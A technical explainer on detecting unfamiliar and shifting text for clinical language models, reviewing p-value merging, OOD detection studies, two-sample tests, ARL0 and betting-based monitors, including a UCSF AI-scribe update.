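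The three p-values come from the same question and the same model, so they are not independent. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, showed how to merge p-values whatever the dependence between them. The plain average is not always a valid p-value. Suppose p₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and p₂ equals 0.1 − p₁ when p₁ is at most 0.1 and equals p₁ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their average is at most 0.05 10% of the time instead of 5%. Doubling the average corrects this, and no smaller factor works in general.

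Other kinds of average need other constants. The general form is

p_merged = a × [(p₁ʳ + … + p_Kʳ)/K]^(1/r),

where r = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, r = −1 the harmonic mean, and the limits r → 0 and r → −∞ the geometric mean and the smallest p-value. The table compares the constants in Gupta and colleagues' paper with the smallest valid ones for three p-values. The last two columns merge p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30.

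| Average | Constant in the paper | Smallest valid constant | Merged p, paper's constant | Merged p, valid constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Geometric | e = 2.72 | 2.52 | 0.169 | 0.157 |
| Harmonic | ln 3 = 1.10 | 2.75 | 0.042 | 0.105 |
| Smallest (Bonferroni) | 3 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The constant for the harmonic mean is wrong. Vovk and Wang derive ln K only as a limit for a very large number of p-values, K, and state that it is not valid for finite K. For K = 3, their exact formula requires solving y² = 3[(y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y], which gives y ≈ 1.82, and the constant is then (y + 3)²/[3(y + 1)] ≈ 2.75. Their table lists ratios to ln K, although its heading presents them as the constants themselves. The entry for K = 3 is 2.50, which multiplied by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 gives 2.75. Even with 400 p-values, ln K is still about a third too small.

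In the example, using the paper's constant would raise an alarm at the 5% level, but using the valid one would not. In the worst case, the false alarm rate would be about 12.5% despite a nominal limit of 5%. The error doesn't affect AUROC, since multiplying every p-value by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The main results also use the arithmetic mean, for which the paper gives the correct constant.

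### The results for the two medical models

Gupta and colleagues used two sets of OOD questions. COVID-QA has 2,019 questions about scientific articles on COVID-19, and MedMCQA has over 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They removed the eye questions from MedMCQA before testing EYE-LLaMA. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
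|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| p-value, layer 15 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| p-value, layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-value (arithmetic) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Merging raised AUROC over layer 7 alone by 0.06 to 0.08 for EYE-LLaMA but only 0.02 for MentaLLaMA, so a hospital using MentaLLaMA could get most of the benefit from one layer. The choice of average mattered more for EYE-LLaMA, whose AUROC on COVID-QA fell from 0.83 with the arithmetic mean to 0.67 with the smallest p-value. When Gupta and colleagues used each model's normal questions as OOD text for the other, AUROC was 0.93 for MentaLLaMA and 0.82 for EYE-LLaMA.

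The first two rows of the table should show almost the same AUROC, because a higher novelty score always gives a lower or equal p-value, so both rank the questions in nearly the same order. But the reported figures for EYE-LLaMA's layer 7 on COVID-QA are 0.53 and 0.77. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have treated unchanged answers differently in the two calculations, but until someone resolves this, the other figures also deserve some caution.

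Gupta and colleagues attribute MentaLLaMA's excess false alarms at the higher limits to unrepresentative calibration data. But they split the in-domain questions at random, with 20% for calibration and 80% for testing, and the bound only requires those two sets to be exchangeable, which a random split ensures.

One possible cause is that the pseudocode merges the p-values without the constant factor of 2. If the actual program does the same, normal questions would have an average p-value below 0.5 about half the time, whether the layers always agree or are independent. The false alarm rate would then be close to 50% at a limit of 50%, and a small disturbance could push it over. At low limits, the rate would stay within the limit in both cases. With the factor of 2, layers that always agreed would produce a rate of only 25% at the 50% limit.

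The handling of unchanged answers could also contribute. Suppose a question gets a p-value of 0.10 in layer 7, and its answer never changes in layers 15 and 22. An answer that never changes is at least as robust as any calibration answer, so its p-value in those two layers should be 1. The average across the three layers would be 0.70, and doubling it would give 1.40, which is capped at 1. Leaving out the two layers gives a merged p-value of 0.20 instead, which makes an alarm more likely.

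### Did the detector recognise the subject or the format?

EYE-LLaMA's normal questions are a mix of multiple-choice and descriptive ones, MentaLLaMA's are long descriptions with reasoned answers, and MedMCQA is entirely multiple choice. Changing a multiple-choice answer takes only a switch from one option to another, and Gupta and colleagues found evidence in EYE-LLaMA's questions that such answers are easier to change. About 41% of the questions whose answers changed with up to 10 neurons turned off required a choice between options, compared with 17% of those that needed up to 30 neurons off and 10% of those that needed up to 50. They note that this fits the better results on MedMCQA.

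COVID-QA has the opposite problem. Its questions have no answer options, but they come with passages that average about 6,000 tokens, and LLaMA 2 can take in only 4,096 at a time. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they shortened the passages or left them out. If the models received very long inputs, counting tokens might have separated COVID-QA questions from normal ones just as well.

Format probably doesn't explain all of the separation, since EYE-LLaMA still had an AUROC of 0.82 on MentaLLaMA's questions, which are mostly descriptive. But the experiments can't show how much comes from the subject. A better test could measure this by varying subject and format separately, as the invented figures below illustrate.

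| Share of questions flagged | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| About the eye | 5% | 45% |
| About another subject | 15% | 60% |

A study that compared only open-ended eye questions with multiple-choice questions on other subjects would find 5% against 60%. In this example, the change of format accounts for 40 to 45 points of that 55-point difference, and the change of subject for only 10 to 15. The eye questions that Gupta and colleagues removed from MedMCQA would have been a good control. If EYE-LLaMA's detector flagged them as often as the other exam questions, it would be responding to the exam format or source.

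### Up to 19 answers for one question

Polysemantic Dropout takes a lot of computation. Each question needs the original answer and up to six altered answers for each of three layers, which makes up to 19 answers, plus up to 18 judgements by GPT-4o. A hospital that checked 1,000 notes a day could need 19,000 generated answers and 18,000 judgements, compared with 2,000 scoring passes for the likelihood ratio. The answers sent to GPT-4o may also contain details about patients. The hospital must also be able to switch off individual neurons, which providers of closed models don't allow.

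The extra computation might be worthwhile if the method detected more than scores that need less computation, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They claim improvements of 2% to 37% in AUROC over other versions of the dropout score. They did not compare the method with perplexity, the likelihood ratio, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or the model's confidence, all of which also work with conformal calibration.

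### An earlier test with multiple-choice questions throughout

*Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024), an older study, gives some idea of how the standard scores perform on medical questions. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MedMCQA and used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as OOD text. Every question had answer options, so the two datasets differed much less in format than those in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

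Salimbeni and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds two small matrices, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx. They kept these matrices separate after training, although developers usually merge them into the main weights, and used the intermediate result Ax as a feature. Ax has 16 numbers at each of two places in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in total (the paper gives the product as 2,048). These numbers are meant to represent what the model learned from medical questions, and so to respond more to small departures from them.

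The table gives the AUROC. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects the ordinary one using a background corpus, here questions about biomedical research abstracts.

| Score | Law | Computer science | Biology | Clinical knowledge | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.712 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.383 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.428 | 0.312 |
| Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.814 | 0.733 |
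| Relative Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.688 | 0.730 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.828 | 0.762 |

Nearly every distance score separated law and computer science from medicine almost perfectly. On clinical knowledge, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance with last-layer features but reached 0.814 with LoRA features. Using the background corpus raised the last-layer result to 0.688, a smaller improvement than the LoRA features gave. A hospital that tunes its own open model could try LoRA features with little extra work.

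It is unclear in what sense the anatomy column is "near OOD", because anatomy is one of MedMCQA's 21 subjects and the model had trained on anatomy questions. A detector that separates MMLU's anatomy questions from MedMCQA's is probably responding to the source or wording, which is a background shift. A low AUROC might then be a good result for a hospital that only wants to detect unfamiliar subjects, but it is a failure for one that wants to detect every change of source.

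Salimbeni and colleagues also tested whether a question's novelty predicted that the model would answer it wrongly. The Mahalanobis distance with LoRA features identified wrong answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.531 on MedMCQA, 0.523 on near OOD questions and 0.509 on far OOD ones. Adding the entropy of the model's answer raised these scores only to 0.589, 0.576 and 0.543.

### Complaints that fit none of the diagnoses

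Medical experts checked the near OOD texts in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*. These included the dental complaints, such as loose dentures, that fit none of the three mouth conditions the model could choose from. In a second task, the model chose from six diagnoses, including asthma, jaundice and dengue, and the OOD texts described problems such as migraine and stomach complaints. Both sets of texts are much closer than law questions to what a triage system might receive by mistake.

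The study's main method, M-SMC, uses simulation to estimate the probability of each diagnosis. It starts with many guesses at the diagnosis, and for each one a language model writes an invented description of a patient with that condition. An encoder compares each description with the real complaint. The method keeps the guesses whose descriptions resemble the complaint, then repeats the process with a stricter standard of resemblance. Each diagnosis's probability is its final share of the guesses. If the complaint belongs to none of the diagnoses, no diagnosis should have a much larger share than the others.

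The study measures this with predictive entropy,

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k,

which is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, when six diagnoses are equally likely. On the OOD descriptions in the six-diagnosis task, M-SMC had an entropy of about 2.5 bits with all four language models tested. That corresponds to roughly 28% for one diagnosis and 14% for each of the others. Probabilities taken directly from the models had an entropy of 1.0 to 2.1 bits. When the models stated their confidence in words, it was only 0.7 to 1.2 bits, and 0.7 bits is what a model would get if it gave one diagnosis 81% and another 19%.

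High entropy on OOD text is useful for detection only if normal cases have lower entropy. There is some evidence that they do, because with one of the language models, AlpaCare-7B, M-SMC put 88.5% of the normal cases in this task in its high-confidence group. But the study reports entropy on OOD text instead of AUROC or false alarm rates, so a hospital can't work out how many alarms to expect. A variant called D-SMC had an entropy of 1.5 to 1.8 bits, within the range for the models' own probabilities.

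High entropy can also arise in two situations that need different responses. A complaint of fever and aching joints might fit both dengue and arthritis, in which case the patient needs more tests. A migraine fits none of the six diagnoses, so the system shouldn't choose any of them.

Simulation may not be necessary either. On published case reports, the study compared M-SMC with a simple classifier that measures how close a case lies to the average embedding of each diagnosis. After calibration on labelled cases, this classifier was slightly better at ranking its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.922 for M-SMC. The comparison covered only errors on normal cases, so it doesn't show which method detects OOD text better. M-SMC needs no labelled cases or access to the model's internals, but it takes roughly 15 to 25 seconds per patient. Both methods need a fixed list of diagnoses,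 so neither can be used with a model that summarises hospital stays.

### Legal and technical text

Hofmann and colleagues ran a harder test on non-medical specialised text than the law questions in MMLU. Their English–French translation model was trained on WMT15, a general translation collection, and they used sentences from law, medicine and information technology as OOD text. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of OOD texts the detector misses when it passes 95% of normal texts.

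| Score | Information technology | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.933, 38% | 0.786, 67% | 0.605, 91% |
| Nearest neighbours, output | 0.951, 32% | 0.824, 66% | 0.650, 92% |
| Perplexity, output | 0.913, 45% | 0.731, 70% | 0.451, 91% |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.956, 22% | 0.802, 62% | 0.632, 89% |

The best AUROC for law was only 0.650, from nearest neighbours on the model's output. Every score in the table missed about nine out of ten legal sentences. Perplexity did worse than chance because it tended to be somewhat lower for the model's translations of legal sentences than for its translations of normal text.

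Legal text was therefore almost trivial to detect in one study and almost impossible to detect in the other. The difference in reference corpora probably accounts for much of this. Salimbeni and colleagues compared law with medical exam questions, whereas WMT15 includes European Parliament proceedings and United Nations documents, whose formal English resembles legislation. A detector may therefore score a legal sentence as fairly normal even though its dataset is labelled OOD. A hospital could see the same effect with insurance letters or consent forms if its reference corpus already contains administrative text.

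These tests used legal text only as OOD text, so they don't show how well a legal model would detect a medical question, or how a model for contracts would handle criminal judgments. Evidence on finance and science is thinner. Liu and colleagues' banking requests were short customer questions, not financial reports, and COVID-QA draws on scientific articles but was used only as OOD text for medical models.

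### Hospital notes and current models are missing from the tests

Gupta and colleagues, Salimbeni and colleagues and the clinical classification study used exam questions, social media posts, research articles, invented cases and published case reports. None used notes from a hospital's own records. Published case reports come closest, but doctors write them for readers who don't know the patient, usually in full sentences. They are unlikely to contain copied paragraphs, half-empty templates or abbreviations that only one ward uses. Zadorozhny and colleagues used real hospital records, but only as tables of measurements and categories.

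These experiments also did not include current frontier models. Most used open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, and Hofmann and colleagues used even smaller ones. Larger models may separate unfamiliar text better, as Liu and colleagues found with banking requests, but they are also trained on more subjects. Hofmann and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work. They expect difficulty dealing with secret training data, finding text that is truly OOD for such broad models, and defining what is normal after several stages of training.

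A hospital can run a more relevant test with its own notes. It could build a detector for adult medicine and use notes from the children's ward, matched for length and template, as near OOD text. It could then compare the detector's scores on adult notes from before and after a template change to see how strongly the detector reacts to layout alone. Token count should be one of the baselines. If it separates the two wards' notes as well as the detector does, the notes were not well matched for length and the test should be repeated with new ones.

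## How is a change across a stream of notes detected?

In the pneumonia winter described earlier, pneumonia notes rise from 5% to 15% of the total, but each one looks ordinary, so a detector that scores one text at a time will miss the change. To detect it, a hospital has to compare a batch of recent notes with a batch from the reference corpus. This is a two-sample test, and its null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same distribution.

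### Comparing two batches

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares batches by the average similarity of their texts. A function called a kernel turns the distance between two embeddings a and b into a similarity, often k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are two old notes and y and y′ are two new ones, then

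MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y).

Suppose pairs of old notes have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs of new notes also average 0.60, and pairs with one old and one new note average 0.55. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. If nothing had changed, it would be close to 0. To judge whether 0.10 is large, a program can pool all the notes, split them at random into two batches 1,000 times and recalculate MMD² each time. If 12 of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013.

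The other common approach is to train a classifier to tell old notes from new ones, then test it on notes held back from training, half of them old and half new. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. If it is right on 116 of 200 notes, the old and new notes probably differ, because chance would produce a result at least this good less than 2% of the time.

In the pneumonia winter, the best rule would be to label every pneumonia note as new and every other note as old. This rule would be right for 15% of the new notes and 95% of the old ones, or 55% overall. Tripling the number of pneumonia notes therefore makes the batches only slightly easier to tell apart, and a test would need hundreds of held-out notes to detect the difference reliably.

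Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried both approaches on 130,486 retinal photographs. The study used images rather than text, but it shows how much the number of examples needed to detect a shift can vary. In most of its tests, the new batch came from one subgroup of the reference data, such as patients with other eye diseases. No single image was unusual, so a detector that checks each image separately could not have found the shift. The table gives the results for the classifier.

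| New batch | Training images from each batch | Test images from each batch | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Only women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |
| Images too poor to interpret | 100 | 50 | 100% |

The last row shows an out-of-distribution shift, because the reference data contained no such images. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which may explain why the shift in patient sex was much harder to detect. The classifier generally did better than MMD. When both used the same low-resolution images, the classifier detected 98% of the quality shifts and MMD detected 42%. Both methods had a false alarm rate of around 5%, as intended.

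The classifier needs new examples for training as well as for testing. If text required the same 1,000 new examples as the image tests in the first two rows, a department that writes 200 notes a day would need five days to collect them.

### Why a daily test raises so many false alarms

A hospital that runs a two-sample test at the 5% level every day can expect 0.05 × 365, or about 18, false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one in the first two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

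Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored language models that grade other models' answers. A test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. On streams that did change, some of its apparent detections were alarms raised before the change. A betting test, described below, raised a false alarm on only 3% of unchanged streams.

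Some monitors use a fixed cut-off instead of a significance level, which can cause even more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of personal data that did not change. One detector, the population stability index, compares histograms and is widely used in industry. With its standard cut-off of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. The cut-off is the same for every batch size, so random variation in small batches exceeded it.

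A hospital could use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, the limit for each test would be about 0.014%, and the chance of any false alarm would be at most 5%. But such strict tests miss more real changes. Singh writes that a correction for the number of features greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables list the same counts with and without it.

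### Average run length and detection delay

A monitor that runs for years will probably raise a false alarm eventually, so statisticians measure how long this takes. The average run length, or ARL0, is the average number of observations before a monitor raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. If τ is the time of the alarm and τ* the time of the change, then

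ARL0 = E[τ] when nothing changes, and expected delay = E[τ − τ* | τ > τ*].

Research papers usually give both in observations, which a hospital needs to convert to calendar time.

| ARL0 | At 10 notes a day | At 200 notes a day | At 1,000 notes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 notes | 10 days | half a day | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 notes | 100 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 notes | 2.7 years | 50 days | 10 days |
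| 100,000 notes | 27 years | 1.4 years | 100 days |

At 200 notes a day, a monitor with an ARL0 of 1,000 notes would raise its first false alarm after five days on average. If staff restarted the monitor after each alarm, they could expect about 73 false alarms a year, four times as many as from the daily test at 5%. That figure is a rough guide because, as *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out, an ARL0 guarantee covers only the first false alarm and does not limit how many follow after restarts.

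An average can also hide very early false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm at note 1 half the time and at note 1,999 otherwise would have an ARL0 of 1,000 but be too unreliable to use. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes this objection and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

The shortest possible detection delay grows slowly as ARL0 increases. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), for a monitor with an ARL0 of at least 1/α, this delay grows roughly as log(1/α)/D, where D measures how much the distributions before and after the change differ. Raising ARL0 from 1,000 to 10,000 notes makes false alarms ten times rarer but lengthens the shortest possible delay by only about a third.

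The pneumonia winter is a convenient example, because the only change is that 15% of notes are about pneumonia instead of 5%. Here

D = 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.070.

With an ARL0 of 1,000 notes, the best possible delay is about ln(1,000)/0.070, or just under 100 notes. With an ARL0 of 100,000, it is about 160. At 1,000 notes a day, a monitor could detect the change within about four hours while raising a false alarm only every 100 days on average. But this assumes that someone knew in advance to watch for pneumonia and knew how much it would increase.

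### Monitoring by betting

Hospitals rarely know in advance what will change in their notes. A monitor that tracks one subject may miss changes in others, and one that tracks how unusual the notes are overall may be slow to detect any particular change. A monitor can avoid this choice by searching past notes for whatever has changed most, but such a search always finds some difference, so ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms.

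Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a betting game. Before each note arrives, the monitor bets on how it will differ from normal notes. If nothing has changed, no strategy should make money on average, however it uses the earlier notes. A large profit is therefore evidence of a change.

1. Using only the notes up to t − 1, the monitor chooses a witness function f_t, which should give higher values after a change than before it. A simple one gives 1 to a note that mentions pneumonia and 0 to any other.
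2. Note X_t arrives. The monitor calculates the return by comparing the note with a calibration set of m normal notes Z_1, …, Z_m:

   r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) Σ_i f_t(Z_i).

3. It updates its total wealth, starting from M_0 = 0:

   M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ r_t).

4. It raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α.

If 5% of the calibration notes mention pneumonia, a new note that mentions it gives a return of +0.95, and any other note gives −0.05. The constant λ is the share of wealth bet on each note, and it must be small enough that one bad return cannot wipe out the wealth. The 1 in the formula is new money that the monitor adds with every note, because nobody knows when a change will come and a monitor that started with a single sum might lose most of it before then.

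Take α = 0.01, so that the alarm sounds at 100, and λ = 0.5. In this example, every note gives the same return.

| Note | M if every return is 0 | M if every return is +0.4 | M if every return is −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 16 | **104.9** | 3.9 |
| 100 | **100** | | 4.0 |

When returns are zero, wealth equals the total staked so far and reaches 100 at note 100. When returns are +0.4, each step multiplies wealth by 1.2 and the alarm comes at note 16. When returns are −0.4, wealth never rises above 4.

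The case where every return is 0 also helps explain why the method controls ARL0. If nothing has changed, the average wealth when the monitor stops cannot exceed the average amount staked, which is one unit per note. Wealth is at least 1/α when an alarm sounds, so on average at least 1/α notes must have arrived by then. An α of 0.01 therefore means an ARL0 of at least 100 notes, not a 1% chance of a false alarm.

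At 200 notes a day, an ARL0 of 100 means a false alarm about every half day. To get one false alarm a year, the hospital would need a threshold that gives an ARL0 of 73,000. With returns of +0.4, the alarm would then come at note 52 instead of note 16.

Statisticians call a process with this property an e-detector, a term Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in *E-detectors* (2022). *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that e-detectors limit the distribution of false alarm times as well as their average. For example, the chance of a false alarm within the first n notes is at most αn, which rules out the monitor that raises an alarm at note 1 half the time.

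The earlier theory requires a return whose expected value is known to be zero or less when nothing has changed, but for a stream of free text, nobody knows the true average of a witness function on normal notes. Zhou and colleagues' main theoretical contribution is to replace this true average with the average over the calibration set and prove that the ARL0 guarantee holds in the limit as that set grows.

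### How the monitor finds something to bet on

Zhou and colleagues build the witness function from a classifier. As notes arrive, the monitor estimates when a change may have happened, trains a logistic regression to separate the notes before that point from those after it, and applies the trained classifier to the next note. If nothing has changed, the classifier finds only chance patterns, which should not hold in later notes. The classifier must not use the calibration set, or the comparison in step 2 would no longer be fair.

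This adaptive monitor has four versions. One uses ordinary text embeddings, and another uses 32 features that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from those embeddings. A third uses concepts that people can read. To find them, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists key phrases for each text, and a program groups the phrases and finds which groups have become more or less common. GPT-4.1-mini then turns those groups into yes-or-no questions and answers them for every text. The fourth, an ensemble, averages the wealth of the embedding and concept monitors.

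They compared these with monitors that measure one fixed quantity. One measured the distance from the centre of the calibration texts. Another measured the similarity to a written description of the change, which a real hospital wouldn't have in advance.

| | Restaurant reviews | Rheumatology notes |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Reviews that mention ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | The vendor updates an AI scribe |
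| Text monitored | The review | A doctor's edits to the scribe's draft |
| Texts before and after the change | 50 and 300 | 100 and 150 |
| Fastest monitors | Concepts, then ensemble | Ensemble and embeddings |

On the restaurant reviews, the concept monitor soon began using questions such as whether the review mentioned the ambiance or atmosphere. A single question captured nearly the whole change, so this monitor was only slightly slower to detect it than one given the true direction of change in the embeddings. The fixed monitor, which used a written description of reviews about ambiance, was surprisingly slow. A written description of a change may be a poor guide to how the embeddings will move, even if it is clear to a person.

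### The AI scribe at UCSF

The rheumatology notes came from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where an AI scribe drafts notes that doctors then correct. On 25 February 2026, the vendor updated the scribe but did not disclose what it had changed. Zhou and colleagues collected the section on the patient's present illness from 300 notes in the 60 days before the update and 190 in the 60 days after it. For each note, the monitor received the words the doctor had added, removed or replaced, with a few words of context.

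All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and embedding monitors were the fastest, probably because the update restructured and shortened the whole draft. Such a broad change affects many features of an embedding at once, whereas the concept monitor tracks only a few questions.

The concept monitor was slower, but its questions gave staff some idea of what had changed. In one stream, the share of notes where the edit removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%. The hospital's AI operations team found this monitor more useful for deciding what to do next. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the 72 questions active at the end of 18 streams into themes.

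| Theme | Questions | Average share of notes before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content in the draft, or its removal | 46 | 79% | 60% |
| Clinical corrections or omissions | 21 | 56% | 61% |
| Non-clinical corrections or omissions | 5 | 51% | 67% |

The first row matches the view of many of the rheumatologists that the new drafts were better organised and contained less unnecessary information. The second row is harder to interpret, because clinical corrections became slightly more common on average even though many of the doctors said that information on medication had become more precise. In one stream, the share of notes with edits correcting inaccurate information, such as medication orders, rose from 54% to 74%, but the answers to another question showed fewer drafts with missing or wrong treatment details. The same small model proposed the questions, answered them and sorted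 them into themes, so a hospital should read a sample of the edits before drawing conclusions about accuracy.

The experiment tested detection under favourable conditions. Zhou and colleagues knew the date of the update and built streams by drawing notes at random from the pools on each side of it. Each stream drew up to 150 notes from a pool of only 190 written after the update, so repeated runs used many of the same notes. The results come from one department and one update. In the restaurant experiment, the monitors without a language model met their false alarm targets on unchanged streams. Zhou and colleagues argue that this carries over to the concept monitor, but they do not report a similar check on the scribe notes.

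### What 30 calibration notes can guarantee

The ARL0 guarantee holds exactly only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration examples were enough for ARL0 to meet its target, and that ARL0 missed the target only with 10 examples and a target of 10,000. However, they simulated simple numerical data and averaged the results over many calibration sets, whereas a hospital has only one.

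Suppose the witness function is a fixed yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes for half of all normal notes but for only 12 of the 30 calibration notes. A calibration set with 12 or fewer yes answers would occur about 18% of the time. The return on normal notes then averages +0.1 instead of 0. With λ = 0.5, wealth tends to grow by about 2% a note even though the notes have not changed, so the monitor is likely to raise a false alarm well before note 1,000. A witness function that keeps changing is less affected, because an error that raises the return on one bet may lower it on the next. A larger calibration set is still a sensible precaution for a hospital that wants an ARL0 of months.

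The guarantee also depends on the software that reads the notes staying the same. Whenever that software changes, the hospital has to rescore its calibration notes, as with single-text thresholds, and also the earlier notes in the stream. Rescoring adds to the cost of the concept monitor, which was a median of $13.59 per stream of scribe notes.

### Monitoring the scores of deployed text classifiers

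A simpler monitor tracks the output of a model already in use. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this on four classifiers that rate how harmful a chatbot prompt is. A hospital could use the same method to monitor the scores of a program that sorts notes, though the texts in the study were not clinical.

Leong kept the scores of the latest 100 or 200 prompts and compared them with a fixed reference by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

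D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.2, then D is at least 0.3. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 unchanged streams, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima. This allows for the repeated testing within a stream, at least for streams of similar length and make-up.

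The main experiment had 800 runs, one for each combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of changed text, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on an unchanged control stream. This happened in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but in 68 of the 106 failures it did so before the change, and in 45 it raised one on the control stream (seven runs had both problems). With the smaller window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

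This detection rate is high partly because the new texts were so different. Most were harmful prompts that followed harmless ones, a far larger change than a gradual rise in pneumonia notes. In a separate simulation where a small, constant share of scores was changed, the KS monitor with a window of 100 needed a share of 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations over time, needed a share of only 4% to reach the same detection rate, but took about 930 observations.

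Across the classifiers, the monitor raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of control streams. Each stream had 500 prompts, and the monitor ignored the first 200 or 400, depending on the window. If alarms continued at the same pace, the ARL0 would be very roughly 2,000 to 10,000 texts, or 10 to 50 days at 200 notes a day. The estimate is weak because the control streams shared prompts with each other and with one of the streams used to set the threshold.

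The rates also depended on what counted as ordinary traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including conversations and creative writing, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. A hospital that calibrates a monitor on one ward's notes and then applies it to every ward should also expect more false alarms.

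In Leong's comparison, a betting test first seemed better than KS at detecting weak changes, but it had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When both used the same 500 scores, KS was faster at every strength of change in that experiment, and Leong withdrew the claim. This was a simpler betting test that tracked only one score, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that Zhou and colleagues report from learning what to monitor. But it suggests that betting itself is mainly useful for controlling false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) likewise found that a betting method had no false alarms in its tests but took 20% longer to detect a change.

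### Weekly cycles

The proof for Zhou and colleagues' monitor assumes that notes are independent and, until a change, come from one distribution, but hospital notes satisfy neither condition. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that these assumptions also fail for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers and each exchange affects the next.

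Suppose a hospital writes 200 notes every day, and emergency notes make up 20% of them on weekdays and 60% at weekends. A calibration set drawn from whole weeks would contain about 31% emergency notes. If the witness function picks out emergency notes, its return averages about −0.11 on weekdays and +0.29 at weekends. With λ = 0.5, wealth tends to grow by about 11% with each weekend note. Even with a threshold of 73,000, meant to allow one false alarm a year, the monitor would probably raise an alarm within about 100 notes on the first Saturday.

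The hospital can avoid this by comparing weekend notes only with weekend calibration notes. The expected return is then zero on both kinds of day, as long as nothing else has changed. Each kind of day needs enough calibration notes of its own, and holidays or night shifts may need their own too. A simpler remedy is to treat each week as one observation. An ARL0 of 100 would then be almost two years, but the monitor would take weeks to detect anything.

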